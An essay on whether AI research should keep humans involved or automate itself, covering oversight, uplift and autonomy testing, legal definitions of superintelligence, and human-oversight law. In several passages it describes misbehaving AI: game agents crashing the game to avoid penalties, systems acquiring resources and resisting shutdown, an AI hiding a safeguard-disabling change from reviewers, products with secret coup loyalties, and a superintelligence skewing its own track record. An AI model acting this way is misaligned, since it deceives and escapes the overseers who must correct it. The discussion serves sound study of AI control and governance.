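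Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes to a training program, of which one would disable a safeguard and the rest would be improvements. A human reviewer has an 80% chance of catching the harmful change but also rejects 5% of the others, losing about 50 improvements. The review is worthwhile if the harm from losing the safeguard is more than about 62 times the benefit of a typical improvement. If the AI has hidden the change so well that the reviewer has only a 1% chance of catching it, the harm has to be about 5,000 times that benefit. The case for co-improvement therefore depends on how well people can spot faults in the work of a system that may be cleverer than they are.

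Weston and Foerster expect their route to end in a self-improving system too, so it would make the world safer only if people used the years before then to shape that system's goals.

### Two replies from the self-improvement side

In issue 437 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark of Anthropic calls the proposal a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. He wonders whether researchers who see automated AI research coming are "grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist", and answers "Perhaps". He doubts whether co-improvement will happen, but doesn't dispute that it would be safer. Anthropic is one of the companies automating AI research, so Clark is well placed to judge, but his doubt is also convenient for him.

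Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to build self-improving AI. He says in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he has lost many nights' sleep over the risks. He works on it anyway because he thinks that benefits such as curing diseases outweigh the risks, and that somebody will build it whatever he does, so people who care about safety should take part. He adds that self-improving methods can also make AI safer. He and his colleagues have built programs that automatically search for surprising abilities and failures in leading models, which helps developers fix problems.

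Weston and Foerster promise much the same benefits, so the benefits don't favour either route. The argument from inevitability is weaker than it looks, because another well-funded company may make its rivals hurry. Clune's point about automated testing is harder to dismiss. A program can try far more ways of breaking a model than a team of people could, although it will only report what somebody has taught it to count as a failure.

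Researchers from the two camps have worked together. Foerster and Clune both helped create The AI Scientist, a 2024 system meant to automate research from the first idea to the finished paper. Weston and Foerster now contrast their proposal with such systems, saying they want better research and not just more papers.

### A machine with the wrong goals

On the machine route, the main danger is a system that pursues goals nobody intended. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) gives a small example from video games. Researchers penalised AI players for getting killed, hoping they would learn to play well, but some learned to crash the game when they were about to lose. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal could do much worse. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so such a system would have a reason to acquire them and to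 stop people from switching it off. Preventing this is the problem of alignment, which means getting an AI system to want what people want.

Salib, a law professor, uses the same argument against the usual forecast of runaway self-improvement. An AI that builds a better AI can't be sure that its successor will share its goals, and a more capable successor with different goals might take its resources or destroy it. An AI that understood this would hold off on building one until it had solved alignment. Salib predicts that progress would level off for a time near human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

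That condition may not hold. At present, companies decide whether a model works on its successor, and a model that refused would already be disobeying its developers. Salib also acknowledges that an AI might improve itself if it learned how before it could recognise the danger.

### People who have outgrown the checks on them

If people keep choosing the goals, the danger comes more from what they choose. Vinge could not conclude that intelligence amplification was clearly safer, though he had hoped to. He wrote that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite", because people evolved to treat competition as a matter of life and death. A mind built from scratch might be much more benign.

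The AI systems of 2026 don't quite fit that description, because they learned from human writing, which contains plenty of rivalry. A mind without our evolutionary history might lack sympathy as well as aggression. But Vinge's worry about the elite doesn't depend on whether the machine is kind. Ambitious people have always had to deal with others of roughly equal ability, and amplification could end that.

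Rulers also need helpers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could remove this obstacle:

- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state.
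- The leader of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its products, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for hacking, strategy and weapons design.

In all of these cases a human remains in charge of the machine. The plotter may add nothing to the machine's planning, so the pair would show no synergy, but the plotter still decides what the plan is for. Removing each partner in turn therefore shows who does the thinking but not who holds the power. Protection against a coup depends on how many people have to cooperate before the system acts, and one person is enough to satisfy a rule that requires "a human in the loop".

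The two dangers can also occur together. A comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. The plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use other people to control it.

An AI assistant can take power from other people even when its user doesn't intend it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes simulations in which an assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the same space. In one version, the assistant could intervene directly in the environment. The bystander lost power in 96% of the computer-generated settings when the assistant inferred and pursued the user's goal, but in only 27% when it tried to keep the user's options open. More capable assistants weren't consistently worse for the bystander, so an assistant's objective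 may matter more than its ability. The simulated worlds are very simple, though real assistants also serve one customer at a time.

Wider access would help with some of this. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancing human intelligence and writes under the name tsvibt, argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) that a technology available only to a few may let them escape regulation by everyone else. Giving everyone the technology strengthens the majority's ability to regulate the few. But if the technology can do great harm in anyone's hands, wide access also gives the majority many more people to watch.

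### How competition could remove people

Most people will probably lose work to a person with AI before they lose it to AI alone, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues. AI alone may later replace that person too. In 1993 Vinge wrote that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that banning it only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He also expected that any built-in safety rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

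In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues against keeping AI as an adviser. A "tool AI" answers questions and leaves the actions to people, while an "agent AI" acts for itself. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system, Amdahl's law implies that speeding up the rest can never make the system more than twice as fast, so a rival without the human could become much faster. Gwern adds that in human-computer chess from about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

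He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a question. It should never do worse than a tool, because it can always decline to act. Like the argument about ideal teams, this assumes good judgement. Gwern acknowledges that the agent must have learned when not to act.

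Customers add to this pressure. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are trying to make their systems act more independently because users want it and it makes business sense.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from firms to whole societies. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and governments can't function without them. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so the economy is largely people producing things for one another. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and listen to them. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them.

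If AI did most of the work, a firm that kept strict human oversight could lose business to firms that didn't. People would have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, so fewer would be able to do those jobs. Governments would collect more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. They could hand some of that money out, but people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Companies that had grown rich on AI could use their money to influence voters and politicians.

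Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. It doesn't require any AI system to disobey its owner. People might stay comfortable but lose their say over where the economy goes, or AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. On this view, a laboratory that kept its researchers closely involved would still release products into a society that was removing people from other roles.

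Letting a machine decide what to do could be hard to reverse. In the formal model in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026), a person who is unsure of the goal works with a tool that is at least as good as they are at remembering and carrying out steps, and better at deciding what to do. The person succeeds fastest by letting the tool decide. To take that role back, they would have to learn the tool's model of goals and methods, which is typically too large to be worth learning.

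How strongly competition pushes firms to replace people depends on what those people add. If a hybrid outperforms the machine by more than the person costs, a firm that dismisses the person will lose money. Safety is an exception, because most of the benefit goes to outsiders. Suppose a team of reviewers costs $1 million a year and removes a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that would do $5 billion of damage. On average, the reviewers save society $5 million a year. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying out $200 million, they save it only $200,000 a year, so it has a financial incentive to dismiss them even though society would be better off if they stayed.

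### What could keep people involved

Liability law could change the company's decision. If the law made the company liable for all the damage and required it to insure the full amount, the insurer would charge for the full $5 million of expected damage, and the reviewers would pay for themselves. This works for accidents that insurers can afford, but it can't deter a disaster that bankrupts the insurers too or leaves nobody to sue.

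A law that directly requires human involvement delays every competitor equally, so nobody gains by removing the human. Airliners still carry two pilots because regulators require it, even though autopilots do most of the flying. Gwern lists legal regulation and fear of rare disasters among the factors that could slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

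Kulveit and colleagues also propose compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, along with taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, since the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. Countries that refused such rules could end up with the most powerful economies. The example of the pilots supports the case for regulation only up to a point, because a second pilot adds little to the cost of a flight and doesn't slow it down, whereas a human step in AI research might slow a company enough that it loses its lead.

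Some customers prefer people to machines. Chess fans still watch grandmasters, even though software on a phone can beat them, and many patients will want to hear bad news from a human doctor. These preferences could preserve many jobs as long as customers have incomes. They do little to protect the jobs of AI researchers, whose customers buy the model and mostly don't care who designed it.

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that machines designed to imitate people replace them, so workers lose their bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. In Brynjolfsson's view, machines designed to extend what people can do leave them able to insist on a share of the gains, and create more value because they make new things possible. He thinks technologists,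 executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate. Payroll taxes are one example, because a firm pays them on its employees but not on software. He proposes changing what companies build by removing or reversing these incentives, without slowing technology down.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that researchers have hardly tested it. Jeff Bezos's reinvention of the bookshop is a standard example of augmentation, but it probably didn't feel like augmentation to people who worked in the old bookshops. The paper instead questions an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation, and argues that talk of a trap obscures the possibility of democratic control.

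Brynjolfsson's argument also depends on synergy, because without it an employer can dismiss the worker and lose nothing. So subsidies for augmentation would preserve workers' bargaining power only where they produced synergy, and they would have to shift between tasks as improving machines changed where synergy was possible.

Gradual disempowerment may stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. People losing their jobs and influence might well interrupt it, and they would still be able to vote for some time. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection and argue that AI companies would by then have more money to shape public opinion.

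### Making people smarter first

Another proposal would keep humans in charge by making them more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI while science enhances people, who would then solve alignment. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* quotes a footnote giving the two men's view that humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of cognitive ability.

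*Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that smarter humans might be able to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Scientists usually learn by trial and error, but a mistake with a superintelligence might kill everyone. Today's researchers are like alchemists, who couldn't tell a real theory from one that only felt convincing. Asking an AI for the answer doesn't help, because an AI clever enough to find it would be dangerous and nobody could check what it proposed. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein might learn to notice their own wishful thinking, and might eventually expect a plan to work only when it would.

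Yudkowsky and Soares describe humans as "pre-aligned" because even the cleverest people share most of everyone else's motives. Vinge draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same evolutionary history. People inherited sympathy as well as rivalry, so the outcome would depend on who was enhanced and who could overrule them. If Anyone Builds It accepts that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. It proposes starting with visibly altruistic people, enhancing them slowly and having them work in an institution with good incentives. They would still be a small elite, at least at first, whereas Benson-Tilsen's argument for safety relies on making enhancement widely available.

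Machine-based augmentation would be quicker to arrange than biological enhancement, but it is poorly suited to the purpose. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, tsvibt dismisses brain-computer interfaces and software aids as too weak, and also rejects language models. His main objection to interfaces is that nobody knows how to program a computer to do something useful to a brain working on a philosophical problem. Implants would also probably need more than a million connections to have a major effect, and current ones have fewer than 10,000.

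A more basic difficulty is that if a powerful AI does reasoning that the person can't follow, the person is trusting an unaligned system to solve alignment, which the plan was meant to avoid. The improvement has to be in the person's own judgement, or in tools whose results people can check. A small, well-understood program can verify a mathematical proof written by an untrusted AI, so the provably safe systems that Weston and Foerster hope for aren't absurd. But somebody still has to decide whether the theorem describes what people mean by "safe", because a proof checker can't.

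Machine-based aids can therefore support this plan but probably can't replace biological enhancement. MIRI's leaders have also mentioned uploading, which means emulating a living person's whole brain to create a machine with human motives. Benson-Tilsen considers uploading riskier than biological methods because the copy's values might drift and a partly successful emulation could itself become a major advance in AI.

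He prefers germline engineering, in which parents have a child from a cell whose DNA contains many variants associated with high intelligence. He aims for a large number of people seven standard deviations above average, about 205 on the usual IQ scale. He estimates that selection on today's genetic scores could add about 50 points, less than half of the 105 that a child of average parents would need. Biologists also don't yet know how to put such a cell into the right state to develop into a healthy baby. Another objection is that the baby can't consent.

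Time is the most obvious obstacle. *New cause area*, an online discussion of the idea, includes the objection that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, when that child would still be a toddler. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* replies that nobody has made a convincing case for being confident that human-level AI will arrive within 15 years. *If Anyone Builds It* says that enhancement can't run alongside an AI race and that the race has to be stopped first, so its argument doesn't rely on slow AI progress.

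If there were more clever people, more people might build AI. Benson-Tilsen accepts that many of them would work on it, but thinks that enough of the others would see the danger and make the work less respectable. He also uses a reversal test to argue that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk of extinction from AI, because making them less intelligent wouldn't, and today's level is unlikely to be the best possible one. The premise about making people less intelligent is doubtful, since a somewhat less intelligent humanity might have taken another century to invent computers, and would have been safer from AI in the meantime.

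### Facts that would decide the question

Weston and Foerster's safety claim is the easiest to test. A laboratory could plant faults in research done by its strongest model, such as a line of code that quietly weakens a safeguard, then have another AI and a group of people working with AI look for them separately. If the people with AI find more faults than the AI alone, and still do with each new generation of models, their involvement makes the research safer. If the AI alone finds just as many, Clune is right that the search can be automated.

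Gwern and Kulveit et al. would be right if people left their posts, or kept them only in name, where their judgement still prevented harm. Approvals that take seconds and objections that almost never change a decision would be signs of this. Gwern and Kulveit et al. would be wrong if hospitals, airlines and AI laboratories kept people in positions of real authority for years after it had become cheaper to remove them, and did not lose out to rivals in countries that don't require human involvement.

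Whether people or machines are the greater danger depends partly on how hard alignment is. If it is hard, the main threat is a machine that nobody controls, and it is worth accepting a long delay to have people who can understand and stop it. If it is easy, machines will do what their owners want, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's worry is more serious. Keeping a human in charge would then protect everyone else only if that human needed the consent of many others.

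The plan to enhance people before building superintelligent machines requires governments to be able to halt AI development for at least two decades. But the halt would also give today's researchers that time to work on alignment. Enhancement would decide whether alignment is solved only if these researchers couldn't solve it in that time but their cleverer children could.

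## Choosing what a rule should cover

Governments would have to write rules to halt AI development or to make companies keep people involved in it, and they would have to decide what each rule covers. A rule can cover the model, the person or organisation using the model, or the way the two work together.

| The rule covers | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Compulsory tests for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing | A smaller model in expert hands, or abilities that appear after training |
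| The user | A doctor's liability for a wrong diagnosis, whatever software suggested it | Harm that no user intended or could have foreseen |
| The combination | A ban on refusing loans by machine alone | A person who approves everything the machine suggests |

Rules on models are attractive because there are few powerful models and their makers are easy to find. But users can give a model more time, better tools or expert help. A mediocre model used by a good chemist may be more dangerous than a better model used by a novice.

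The traditional approach is to place rules on users. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, a draft book chapter, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) compares software to a pen. A slip of the pen binds the writer, and the law likewise treats an algorithm's error as the error of whoever used it. This approach works well for tools but is harder to apply when a system acts for hours without supervision and does something its user never imagined.

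Some lawyers propose making AI systems legal persons, as companies are. Chesterman disagrees, because a company's decisions can ultimately be traced to human beings. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for a crash, but the car owns nothing. He would rather require traceable code, strict duties of oversight and money set aside to cover potential harm.

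### Testing people with a model

Developers' safety frameworks already cover both routes. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set one threshold for a model that gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical weapons, compared with what they could do with 2021 tools. It set another for a model that can find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human intervention. To check the weapons threshold, a developer needs an uplift test, which compares people who have the model (T) with people who don't (H). To check the hacking threshold, the developer needs an autonomy test, which examines the model alone (M).

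*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift test in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet, without chatbots or AI search summaries. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Both groups got goals, a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory that included useless materials, and could try as often as they liked.

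The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

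The intermediate results were more favourable to the models. People who used the models succeeded at cell culture more often (68.8% against 55.3%, P = 0.059) and about six days sooner. A larger share of them also reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

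The models helped least with DNA assembly, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. A trained biologist might have noticed these errors, but a novice probably couldn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

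A language model can't hold a pipette, so M, its score without a human, was zero on these tasks, and any uplift would also have been synergy. This would change if models could run a robotic laboratory, because a test of novices would then not measure what the model could do alone.

A rule based on uplift has to specify how much uplift is too much, and for whom. For the core tasks, the statistical model's estimate was a 1.32-fold increase in the success rate. Applied to a rate of 6.6%, that is about two more successes for every 100 novices who try, which matters far more if thousands try than if ten do. The estimate also doesn't apply to trained virologists, who start from a much higher H and can judge the advice better.

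The result is also out of date, because OpenAI and Anthropic released new models during the eight weeks of the trial and stronger ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

### Testing the model alone

Autonomy tests are quicker to repeat. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that it would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

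A month later, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, a difference between 3 and 6 would arise by chance more than a third of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before, so the improvement was probably real. A rule that required one test per named model would have missed the improvement.

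The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute's staff told the model to attack and gave it access to the network, there were no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. In another way the test was too hard, because the model was still improving when it reached its computing limit, so an attacker with more money might have got further.

The institute published completion rates for models only. The 20 hours is an estimate of how long the simulation would take a human, not a measurement, and no group of people attempted it with a model's help. The results therefore can't show whether a hacker using Mythos Preview would do better than Mythos Preview alone. An attempt that stalls at step 22 counts as a failure, but an experienced hacker might solve that one problem and let the model continue.

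A rule based only on autonomy tests and novice-uplift trials could miss dangerous models. A model could fail an autonomy test and still be dangerous when experts use it, and one that gave novices no uplift might still be dangerous acting on its own. Testing for both dangers would require a third kind of trial, in which experts try to get as much as they can out of the model. Such trials are expensive, and the experts would need to be as skilled as the attackers the rule is meant to stop.

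### Three definitions of superintelligence

Other proposed rules depend on the word "superintelligence". Three recent American texts use it so differently that a system could be superintelligent under one and not another.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". An introductory note describes superintelligence as something that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The note contrasts this with AI tools, which it welcomes, so the petition doesn't seem to be aimed at people who use AI to think better.

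But "all humans" is ambiguous. If it includes people with access to the same AI, they could always copy its answers, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies, so almost no machine could outperform them. A legal version of the ban would have to specify humans without that AI. The current version is a petition with no legal force. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports more than 133,000 signatories, although an undated copy of the petition shows 71,390.

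The second text is a bill in the US Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on September 29th 2025. To count as "artificial superintelligence" under the bill, an AI must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can work autonomously for long periods, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives.
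- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The definition requires much less ability than Bostrom's, since matching people at most tasks is enough, but more independence, since even a brilliant system wouldn't qualify if it couldn't alter itself. A person working with a model wouldn't qualify either, though the model might if it could easily be made to work without the person.

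Very little in the bill depends on this definition. Developers of any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, superintelligent or not, would have to submit it to government testing before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover both routes, since the bill's list of incidents includes weapons made by foreign adversaries as well as systems that deceive their operators or resist shutdown. The bill mentions superintelligence mainly when describing the advice the testing programme would give Congress, including options for nationalisation.

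The bill hasn't become law. As of June 2026, its latest action was its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025). It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

The third text is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29th 2026. Under the accord, every company is "responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The companies promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. These promises cover the companies and their leading models, whether or not those models count as superintelligent, but not the people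 who use them.

The government's definition of the term comes from an executive order that Trump signed the same day. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that the order tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and, for now, gives the new term the same legal meaning. That meaning covers a "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. § 9401*), which includes an ordinary spam filter.

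| Would it count as superintelligence? | Petition | Bill | Executive order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that far outperforms everyone at everything but can't alter itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| An autonomous machine that matches people at most tasks and might alter itself to escape control | No | Yes | Yes |
| A scientist who outperforms everyone with a model's help | No | No | The model only |
| A spam filter | No | No | Yes |

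The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* points out that the accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method either. The executive order gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence", which only Congress could enact.

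A hybrid falls outside all three definitions. This does no harm if the machine supplies nearly all the ability, since rules on the machine would then be enough. But it leaves a gap if people and a modest model can together do something dangerous that neither could do alone. Lawmakers can close the gap by banning the result. Laws against making biological weapons already work this way, and apply whether the maker used a textbook or a chatbot. However, punishment does little to deter people who don't expect to be caught or who are willing to die.

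### What human oversight duties require

Rules on the combination usually require human oversight. The best known is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or lenders use to score borrowers. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote face-recognition system, at least two competent people must confirm it separately, with some exceptions for police and border control. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

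These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. They will now apply from December 2nd 2027 to most high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from August 2nd 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys.

Article 14 doesn't require the overseer to improve the results. When a machine is better than a person at a task, the two together tend, on average, to score lower than the machine alone, so an overseer who overrides it freely could make decisions worse. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, but not the opposite mistake of trusting it too little, which the radiologists in the knee-scan study made.

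An organisation could reduce the damage by overseeing the system as a whole instead of every decision. Suppose a benefits office uses a machine to decide 10,000 claims a month, and the machine gets 200 wrong. With so few errors, people who reviewed every claim could easily overturn more correct decisions than wrong ones, so it may be better to let the decisions stand and have an auditor slowly check a random 500. In a normal month the auditor would find about 10 errors. If a faulty update raised the error rate to 10%, the auditor would find about 50 and could stop the system. Article 14 seems to allow this, because it requires people to be able to override the machine but not to review every case. Claimants would still need a way to appeal.

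An older European rule shows how hard it is to regulate a combination of human and machine. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to "solely" automated decisions with serious consequences. A company might try to avoid this by paying a clerk to approve whatever the computer suggests. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice limited a related workaround by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court was in effect asking whether the human at the bank made a difference, which is also what the removal test is meant to determine.

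Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He looked at 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, and that their presence makes faulty systems look acceptable. He proposed that before public agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. A three-arm experiment on the agency's own cases would supply some of that evidence.

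### Reasons for oversight other than accuracy

A person who adds nothing to accuracy may still be worth keeping, partly for accountability. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, divides accountability into being open about what one did, having to justify it, and facing consequences if it was wrong. A machine can be open to inspection, but unlike a named official, it can't lose its job. The risk of losing a job gives the official a reason to be careful, and naming an official gives victims somebody to question.

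This works only if the official has real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a largely automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. An overseer with ten seconds per case would be in that position. An employee would be punished for the company's design, even though the company was formally accountable.

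Legitimacy is another reason. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing more than others doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. COMPAS is a commercial program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider its predictions when sentencing, provided that they came with written warnings about the program's limits and did not determine the sentence. Even if COMPAS had predicted better than judges, which later research made doubtful, a defendant could reasonably object to losing his freedom for reasons that the program's owner kept secret.

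The power to stop the system is the reason that depends least on the overseer's ability. A night guard who couldn't design a furnace can still shut it down when the alarm sounds. But somebody has to notice that something is wrong, and a system that hid its mistakes would not set off the alarm.

These reasons call for different people. Accuracy requires an expert with knowledge the machine lacks, and accountability requires someone with enough authority and time to deserve the blame. For legitimacy, the decision-maker may have to be a judge or an elected official, however good the machine is. A single engineer could hold the power to stop the machine. A rule that only requires "a human in the loop" doesn't specify which of these people is needed, so a company will choose the cheapest.

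### Rules for augmented people

If a machine becomes part of a person, as with a brain implant, a rule on the device is also a rule on that person's body. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It advises against non-medical use by children and young people and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. It also calls for explicit consent and urges governments to keep the technology affordable.

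Binding laws have mostly dealt with data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete the brain data it had collected from a former senator who had bought its headset. Colorado and California passed laws in 2024 that treat neural data as sensitive personal information, and other states have followed. California's definition covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes anything inferred from other kinds of data. It would cover a company's inference about a user's mood if the company drew it from brain signals, but not if it drew it from the user's typing.

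These laws protect augmented people from companies and employers, but do little about what augmented people might do to others or the advantages they might have. AI glasses could help someone in an exam as much as an implant could, without recording any neural data. A rule about cheating would therefore have to cover the help a device gives rather than the device itself. Examiners already take this approach when they allow a dictionary in one exam and ban it in another.

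Fair access depends on what the augmentation is for. Some benefits are positional, meaning that one person gains only by getting ahead of others. If an implant raised every law school applicant's test score by the same amount, the same people would get in, and all the applicants would have had brain surgery. Subsidising that implant would waste money, and a ban might be kinder. Other benefits spread to people who have no implant. If an implant helped scientists find cures, patients would benefit too, and wide access would produce more cures. Many augmentations would have both kinds of benefit, so a government might ban implants in admissions tests but still want them in its laboratories.

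Medical regulators aren't set up to make such choices. They usually weigh a device's risks against its benefit to people with a particular condition, and a healthy customer has no condition to treat. Once a device is on the market, though, American doctors can generally use it for purposes the regulator never considered.

### Whether governing requires comparable minds

Rost argues that theories of government take for granted that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly comparable ability. Citizens can judge a government's reasons because they could follow them with some effort. Legislators can oversee a central bank because they can hire economists who understand it.

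He tests this on an imaginary superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or replace it, and they must renew its authority periodically. He assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. Even so, he concludes that the arrangement has structural failures on four of his six tests:

- legitimacy, because citizens can't assess reasons that they can't follow
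- freedom from domination, because people couldn't effectively contest a system so much more capable than they are
- limits on its role, because its success would tempt legislatures to hand it more tasks
- resilience, because everything would depend on a single system

He thinks better institutions might solve the last two, such as several systems that check one another. Legitimacy and domination would need new political theory. Accountability and people's ability to correct the system, his remaining tests, depend more on technical progress.

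Rost points out that the usual safeguards, which make up for each other's weaknesses, would fail together. Even if a central bank is secretive, legislators can question its governor and appoint a different one. But if the overseers can't judge the system's work at all, they can't tell whether its explanations are honest, whether it deserves a penalty or whether its replacement is any better.

Rost calls a difference in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so his claim that a radical difference defeats those safeguards is true by definition. He answers the charge of circularity by noting that existing institutions do well on some of his tests and badly on others. That shows the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't show that any real machine will reach the point he describes. Whether one does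 has to be checked task by task, because people can often judge a result they couldn't have produced, as patients do when a treatment relieves their pain.

Rost anticipates part of this. He accepts that authority might be legitimate if people could judge it by its record. He adds that a superintelligence might influence the statistics in its record, or change the world so much that nobody could tell how things would have gone without it. He suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes. This seems sensible, and it would exclude many of the decisions that governments find hardest.

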